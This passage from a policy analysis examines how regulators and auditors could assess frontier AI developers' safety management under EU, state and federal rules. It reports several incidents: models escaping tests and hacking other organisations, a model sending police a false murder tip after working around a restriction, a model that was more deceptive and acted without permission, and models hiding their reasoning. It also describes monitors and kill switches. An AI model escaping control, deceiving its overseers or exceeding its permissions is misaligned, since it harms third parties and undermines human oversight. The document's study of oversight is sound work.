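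Money can also fix much of the regulator's shortage of expertise, through better pay and staff on loan from industry. Borrowed staff shouldn't assess their own employer, a rule that INPO already applied to visiting peers. Capture is harder to fix, because a regulator will always need people who understand the industry and may hope to work in it. Rotating inspectors, publishing the reasons for decisions and letting another body review those decisions should help. These measures can't stop senior officials from overruling their experts, but they make it harder to do so unnoticed.

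The conflict between candour and publicity is the hardest to remove. An assessor can publish a verdict and keep the interviews confidential, but managers will still be careful about what they say if the verdict could hurt them. It therefore makes sense to keep confidential peer reviews alongside a regulator that reports publicly, and to require the peers to tell the regulator about serious danger. Deciding what counts as serious is difficult. If peers must report every weakness, plant staff will treat them like inspectors, but if they report only emergencies, the regulator may learn of a problem when there is little time left to correct it.

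## What may regulators examine inside AI developers today?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to face the kind of questions that regulators ask nuclear and chemical operators. Lawmakers fear that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human direction or escape their developers' control. The main developers had already published safety frameworks, which describe how a company will identify and limit severe risks from its models. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require these frameworks, and the EU expects one from every developer that signs its code of practice.

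The ladder of evidence applies to AI developers with small changes. Accidents and near misses are still at the bottom. The model and its safeguards replace pumps and alarms as the things an outsider can test. The safety framework is the written management system. The higher levels cover what staff do when the framework would delay a launch, how much weight the company gives to safety, and whether the people in charge are competent.

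### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must:

- test it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
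- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale and use
- report serious incidents, and what the company did about them
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack

None of these duties mentions leadership, staffing or culture. Bad management breaks the law only when it results in a poor test, a missed risk or a late report.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever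 is higher, including for false answers or refused access.

The AI Office has strong powers over the model but much weaker ones over the people who run the company. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention entering offices or interviewing staff. An ONR inspector can sit in on a planning meeting at a British nuclear site, whereas the AI Office has to ask for the minutes. It could still learn a good deal by requesting, for example, every proposal to delay a launch in the past year and the reply to each. But it would have to show that it needed the information to assess compliance, and a company that makes decisions in conversation will have few records to hand over.

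### A code that asks about culture

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes much further into how a company manages safety. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. One commitment in its safety and security chapter deals entirely with how the company organises itself.

| Subject | What the signatory promises | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
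|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | To define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it, from the board down | Launch decisions signed by the person whom the framework names; board minutes on a specific risk |
| Resources | To have its management body make sure that these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power | The safety team's requests for people or machines, with the answers |
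| Risk culture | To promote a "healthy risk culture" and a balanced approach to risk | Anonymous staff surveys, pay rules, and what happened after staff raised concerns |

An assessor can check the second promise with simple arithmetic. Suppose a framework requires 12 tests before a launch, each test occupies a set of machines for four days, and the safety team has two sets. The tests will take 24 days. If managers have allowed ten days between the end of training and the launch, the team can finish only four tests. This shortfall is the AI counterpart of a plant with too few technicians, and the assessor can find it without judging anyone's character.

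In the Code's examples of a good culture, leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives do not reward excessive risk-taking. Staff also say in surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and managers act on the reports they get. The NRC does not survey plant workers, but European officials may now ask to see a company's survey results. However, the company runs the survey and knows who will read it, so the answers may be rehearsed.

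The Commission also can't fine anyone for an unhealthy risk culture, since the Code isn't law. It would have to show that the culture led to a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess a risk. COMAH inspectors work in the same way when they score a site's leadership as poor and then issue a notice about its training records. In practice, the Code is useful because it gives the AI Office a reason to ask about budgets and bonuses, and makes it awkward for a signatory to object that these are outside the Office's remit.

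### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

Incidents prompted the Commission's first inquiries. In October 2026 it sent questions to Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, after models they were testing escaped and hacked other organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Both companies have signed the Code.

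The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 4 December, although press reports in October called this an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it plans to open them in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a legal defence. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover a model that was still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that regulators could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

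The Act's text supports each side in part. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks that come from development. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission's case looks reasonably good for a model already on sale, and much weaker for one that no customer has ever used.

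The outcome matters for assessing management because a developer decides how to contain a new model, and how far its own staff may use it, months before customers see it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine those decisions only after the model went on sale.

### Three state laws built on published promises

American states instead make companies publish their promises and keep them. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois have adopted most of its wording. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers will operate their models in all three states.

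| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for those reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
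| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine for breaking the framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer in California to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, how it reviews safety before staff use a model extensively inside the company, and the internal governance that makes sure these processes are carried out. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

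The law therefore requires a written management system and makes it an offence not to follow the system. The company decides what the system contains, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, cautious lawyers have a reason to promise less and word the framework more vaguely. To limit this, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

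The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In all three states, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but the laws reserve that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company without injuring anybody, the developer might not have to report it.

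This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to infer the quality of management from events. The EU's Code is better in this respect, because signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, whether or not anyone was injured.

### Who would notice a broken promise?

California and New York have no routine check on whether a developer follows its framework. Neither law gives officials an express power to inspect a company. An attorney general can investigate and sue, but only with a reason to suspect a violation.

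In California, that reason may come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger or a violation, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors each quarter. The quarterly requirement could be useful because it creates a record of what directors knew and when, which is the sort of record British investigators needed before they could fine TSB's former chief information officer.

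New York has assigned more people to this work. Its new office, DIGIT, is part of the department that supervises banks, and it charges its costs to the developers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A new state research centre will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

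A reviewer in New York could fairly call a framework too vague to count as detailed, but nothing in the act would let DIGIT reject one that was clear but lenient. The act lets DIGIT write rules and consider extra reporting requirements, such as information on what happened after an incident. DIGIT could use these powers to ask for better evidence about management without new legislation, though not to set up anything like a bank examination.

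### What an Illinois auditor has to find out

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure provisions of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act also calls for "a detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them.

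Suppose that a developer's framework makes three promises about any new model that staff will use widely. The safety team will test it first, a named safety executive will read the results, and that executive can stop the rollout. An auditor would have four possible questions to answer:

1. **Does the framework exist?** It is on the company's website and covers all ten subjects.
2. **Did the company follow it?** Staff began to use nine new models widely during the year. The tests on seven were complete beforehand, but those on the other two finished a week late. If the auditor considers this a material deviation, the report must describe it and explain the reasons.
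3. **Do the responsible people have real authority?** The safety executive asked to delay three models. The head of product overruled all three requests, and nobody wrote down why. The executive's power to stop a rollout existed only on paper.
4. **Is the framework strict enough?** It treats a model as dangerous only if it can plan an entire biological attack without human help. The auditor thinks that this threshold is far too high.

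The act requires answers to the first three questions but not the fourth, so the company could get a clean report on compliance with a framework that its own auditor considers reckless. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to cover how the company ensures compliance, not how much risk it accepts.

The third question is the closest any of these state laws comes to assessing management directly. It covers not only paperwork but whether a control works when it gets in the way of a launch. It doesn't test competence, because an executive may have authority without understanding the hazard. The act also gives the auditor access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work but does not mention interviews. An auditor who read only the three requests might never learn that the executive had stopped making requests.

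Illinois doesn't license auditors. The company picks one with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but they still let the company choose its auditor, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

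The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also get the redacted copy, although another clause implies that they may sometimes hold the full one. The published report must list the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, so outsiders can at least judge how thorough the audit was.

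A bad report is not itself a violation, so the attorney general would have to sue over something it revealed, such as the two late tests. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a repeat violation is 0.03% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be 3%. Most companies will probably care more about the embarrassment than the fine.

### Federal access before release

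The federal government examines developers' models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

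Early access lets officials test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. As with the gas detectors at the invented chemical plant, good results wouldn't show how long the protection will last, and officials would learn nothing from them about models the company never releases. The government has shown that it can force a model off the market, which none of the three states can do under their frontier AI laws. Outsiders can't tell what standard it applies, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

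### What a certificate proves

A developer can also volunteer for an audit under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep evidence that its staff are competent, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The organisation must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls the standard lists.

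A certification body first reads a company's documents and then checks whether people follow them. It normally returns for a shorter audit each year and a full one every third year. These audits do examine management, and they should catch a company that has a template for risk reviews but never carries them out.

But the standard is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including one that only sorts job applications, and it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and the scope of the certificate, which could cover a company's commercial chatbot but leave out the research group that trains the next model. The auditor doesn't test the model, and the public usually sees the certificate without the report behind it. A customer can reasonably take the certificate as evidence of an orderly system, but not as evidence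 that the company would delay a profitable launch.

The table sets out what an outsider can learn about a large developer through each instrument, once the state laws are fully in force.

| Instrument | Events | Model and safeguards | Written framework | What people actually do | Culture | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Commission can test the model | Commission can ask for it | Documents and answers on request | Only through its effects | Nothing specific |
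| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | Reports on each model | Full copy to the AI Office | Company's own reviews | Surveys and other signs, collected by the company | Their roles and resources |
| California SB 53 | Mostly those that cause injury or worse | Published summaries of risk assessments | Public, with redactions | Whistleblowers or a state investigation | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
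| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus the state centre's tests of public models | Public, with redactions, and more detailed | A state investigation | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Public, with redactions | Yearly audit | Only what the auditor happens to notice | Whether they have real authority |
| Federal access | Nothing specific | Early access, if the developer agrees | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
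| ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditor sees the company's records | No test of the model | Auditor reads the management system | Auditor checks a sample | Little | Auditor checks their part in the system |

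## How could an AI developer's safety management be assessed?

The new AI laws let officials read many of a developer's documents but give them few chances to watch anyone make a decision. Nonprofit groups began grading developers before most of these laws took effect, and a few of the groups now have people working inside the companies.

### Grades from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest set of grades. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they thought right, and the institute averaged their grades.

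| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The governance grade comes closest to assessing management. It covers the company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who spoke up. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had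 all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. A low grade can therefore mean that a company's practices are bad or only that it is secretive. The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest overall scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers agreed.

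Timing is another problem. By the time evidence collection closed in June, Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, in one case as early as January. Anthropic didn't discover this until July and August, so its B for governance rests on a record missing some of the most relevant facts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

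Other groups look at narrower questions. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, ranks companies' safety frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and the Future of Life Institute borrowed these four headings. Stanford researchers have graded how much developers disclose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies without grading them and finds that they share features such as conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. All this work is useful for spotting weak promises, but someone has to go inside a company to find out whether its staff keep the promises it has made.

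### Letting assessors in

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that developers "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this with audits that verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep and secure access to information that the public can't see. They would examine released products, but also the company's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper also proposes a set of assurance levels and continuous monitoring. Such an audit would reach further up the ladder than the one Illinois will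 require.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of leading developers, is more cautious. It says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. Few regulators would disagree, since the operator has to stay responsible. But the forum limits its advice to assessments that are appropriate "in context", and its report leaves out wider auditing practices.

OpenAI began a trial of something closer to AVERI's idea on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible for the work. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers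 during internal use.

The terms are much more restrictive for assessing management. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

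This access falls well short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The terms may be good enough for testing a model, but an assessor of managers needs to hear from people the managers wouldn't have chosen. ONR's inspectors pick their own interviewees for this reason. Other agreements could usefully copy the term that allows Apollo to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions.

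### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, a model that could not finish a task had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one case, in which a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The website marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it.

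AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, and that Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

| Public evidence | What an outsider can infer about management | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **The event.** The model's instructions ruled out logging in but not submitting forms | Whoever designed the test had set incomplete limits for a model on the live internet | Who approved the test, and whether anyone had objected |
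| **The delay.** Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and 9 more to tell the police | Nobody was watching this kind of test closely while it ran | Why earlier searches had not led to a report, and what managers discussed during the nine days |
| **The response.** Anthropic ended the process and cut internet access for all internal tests | Someone had the authority to impose a costly restriction on every team | Whether leaders needed outside pressure, and how soon they will relax the restriction if it delays a launch |

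The event is weak evidence of whether Anthropic learns from its mistakes, because the model sent the tip five days before the company began checking its tests for break-ins. The delay is more worrying. Anthropic's first check of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, missed one break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins it already knew about.

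That search was complete by 9 September, almost three weeks before Anthropic found the tip. Reviewers may have seen the transcript and judged it less serious, in which case the company needs a lower threshold for telling people. It's also possible that the transcript was never among the 481 million, which would mean the company needs a better list of the tests it runs. Unlike the public, an assessor could find out which happened from the search records.

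A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had a cleaner record that autumn, so these disclosures should also not be counted simply against the developer that made them. The disclosure was not entirely voluntary, however. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that US officials said reporting such incidents was "not optional".

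Anthropic had already published a more revealing account of how it works, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. Anthropic admits that by spring it was creating these environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. Its automated monitors had flagged some of the faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the warnings. The company also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

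The freeze and the reassignment of engineers are good signs, because both slowed work the company wanted to do. But Anthropic chose what to include in its public account. Interviews with the reviewers might show that they dismissed warnings because they were tired, or because another team was pressing them to release an environment. Internal records could show whether dismissals rose before deadlines and when the first engineer complained. An assessor who sat in on a few of these decisions could see how managers behave without relying on what the company publishes.

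Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Pauses and doubts at OpenAI

OpenAI has stopped work several times since its agents escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

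In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that an automated monitor detected this. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Soon afterwards it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

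A pause is better evidence about management than a written promise to pause, because pausing is expensive. But both training pauses came after a model had already got out, so they show how OpenAI reacts to an incident, not whether it would act on a warning. The cancelled release is better evidence that it would, since researchers had raised their concerns during internal testing. Altman still treated that decision as normal business, because the model would not have served users well. OpenAI's public record doesn't show what its leaders would do in the harder case, where customers would love the model and a rival is about to launch.

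According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, leaders can reject the group's recommendations, but outsiders don't know how often they have done so.

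Outsiders can't be sure which safety teams a developer has. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An assessor could probably settle this in an afternoon with OpenAI's staff lists and budgets for June and August.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said that many staff no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a cost,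 and pointed to a recent training delay.

Two dozen unnamed sources can't show what share of staff agree with them, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their doubts also don't prove bad management, because staff at a healthy company would voice doubts about a dangerous model. After researchers did so about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI cancelled it. An assessor would need to know whether these people had already told their managers, and what happened next. If they went to a journalist because nobody inside would listen, that is a serious finding. An anonymous survey of all staff, followed by interviews, would be a much better guide than the leak.

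### A sketch of an assessment

An assessor could start with a handful of questions and follow each one through a recent training run and a recent launch.

| Question | Evidence | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a training run? | Written authority, the permissions in the software, and an unannounced drill with the staff on duty | Staff name different people, or need permission from the manager whose deadline is at risk |
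| Has anyone done so? | A log of every request to stop, including refusals | Many serious alerts and no stops, or stops only after outsiders found the problem |
| What happens to dissent? | Written objections and the replies; private interviews with objectors, including some who have left | No recorded objections to any launch, or objectors who lost influence or their jobs |
| Are safety staff protected? | Plans compared with actual staffing, especially in the weeks before a launch | Product teams borrow safety staff and nobody has to approve it |
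| Is their computing power protected? | Allocation records compared with the tests that the team postponed | The team gets its full share only when no other team wants it |

OpenAI has built a system that should make the second question easy to answer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that every research job needs continuing authorisation to use a model, and loses it within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the order, and OpenAI has not published how often that has happened.

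The number of times staff paused work would mean little without the number of alerts that required a pause. Under the rule that OpenAI adopted in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Suppose an assessor finds 40 serious alerts that staff hadn't shown to be false within 30 minutes, and staff paused the work in only 12 of those cases. The company would have broken its own rule 28 times. The assessor could then ask the people who were on duty why they didn't pause. They might say they thought they needed a director's approval, which would indicate unclear authority. It would be much worse if they said a director had told them to keep going because of a launch.

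A second team could also re-examine a random sample of the warnings that reviewers dismissed. If reviewers dismissed 300 warnings in a quarter and 10 of a sample of 50 were valid, that would suggest about 60 of the 300 were valid. The company would then know how far to trust its reviewers, and a later assessor could repeat the check to see whether they had improved.

An assessor can do all this without a theory of good leadership, by comparing what people did with what the company said they would do and using interviews to find out why the two differ. As with the Illinois audit, a company could pass by adopting undemanding rules, so the assessor should also report any rules that the company's own safety staff consider too lax.

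### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

AI developers change their models, safeguards and organisation within months, whereas a nuclear plant runs for decades with much the same equipment. ONR's five-year interval between an operator's full self-assessments would therefore be too long for AI developers, and even a yearly audit might soon be out of date. Keeping assessors on site, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors, would work better.

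The small number of companies makes this affordable. Only five of the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index have published safety frameworks, and putting a team the size of Apollo's at each of those five would take 30 people in total. But having so few companies also makes it almost impossible to show that assessments predict anything. With nine companies, a correlation between grades and later incidents would have to be at least about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the correlation for culture surveys at nuclear plants was about 0.3.

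Thirty good assessors may still be hard to find. METR is running two assessments at OpenAI and, according to Anthropic, has also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins, initially for eight weeks. Two rivals therefore depend on the same small organisation. METR can compare them, but it also relies on both for access, and either can decline to renew. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that a regulator could remove most of the pressure to please the companies by assigning the assessors and guaranteeing their access.

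There is little agreement about what assessors should look for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its standards could help, although the companies would be assessed against standards they wrote themselves. Nuclear peer reviewers worked under a similar arrangement, backed by a strong government regulator.

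Secrecy is a more familiar difficulty. Developers have good reasons to guard their models and methods from rivals and thieves, but the minutes of a launch meeting rarely need as much protection as the model. An assessor can work on the developer's machines and publish conclusions without technical details.

AI also has almost no history of major accidents, and a clean record would be weak evidence anyway, as the earlier calculation showed. Smaller incidents are becoming common enough to count. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and alleges that the company's internal culture put growth ahead of safety. That number can't yet be compared with Anthropic's, because the companies search their records differently and there is no shared definition of an incident.

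Records are the one big advantage that someone assessing an AI developer has over a nuclear inspector. Software can log and date every action a model takes, every change in permissions and every hour of computing time. Managers also do much of their arguing in written messages. A nuclear inspector who wants to know why a crew postponed a test may have only a form and people's memories.

Reading a random sample of so many transcripts can't rule out rare incidents. Anthropic's software selected 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for Claude to review, leaving about 472 million that nothing had examined closely. If an outsider read 3,000 of the unreviewed transcripts at random and found no incident, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 472,000 transcripts. It would be better to hide 100 staged incidents among the transcripts and count how many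 the company's search finds.

Assessors can also learn more from digital records about what happened than about why. Once managers know that someone will read their messages, some will have difficult conversations in person instead, so assessors still need to conduct interviews.

### Would it be enough to test the models?

Some people would test only the models, not the managers. The models are what can do the damage, and a well-designed test gives the same result whoever runs it. Nobody has to judge whether an executive listens well, and the company stays responsible for how it organises itself. Testers are also scarce, and interviewing managers would leave them less time to find out what a model can do. In AI, a good grade for management could also reassure the public about a conscientious company that can't control what it is building. Good maintenance is known to keep a reactor safe,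 but according to the people Mills interviewed, researchers haven't found a reliable way to control the most advanced models.

This argument strongly supports testing models thoroughly, but gives little reason to rely on testing alone. The developer decides which model the tester sees and when. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so staff use had exposed the company to the model's risks before the results were in. Some models never reach an outside tester. Mills' sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which makes a good test result harder to trust.

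In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests of their abilities, because a contractor's test environment had an unintended internet connection. The company acknowledges that the models behaved recklessly. But a report on their capabilities would not have revealed that Anthropic had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, or that it had usually checked only a sample of test records afterwards. Someone who examined the company's testing procedures could have questioned these choices beforehand.

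Test results also have no effect until somebody acts on them. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in testing, and OpenAI's leaders cancelled it. Another company could get the same results and redefine the threshold, or release the model with a warning. If no one yet knows how to make the strongest models safe, the most important safeguard left is the willingness of a few executives to withhold them. An assessor can look for evidence of that willingness in the executives' past decisions.
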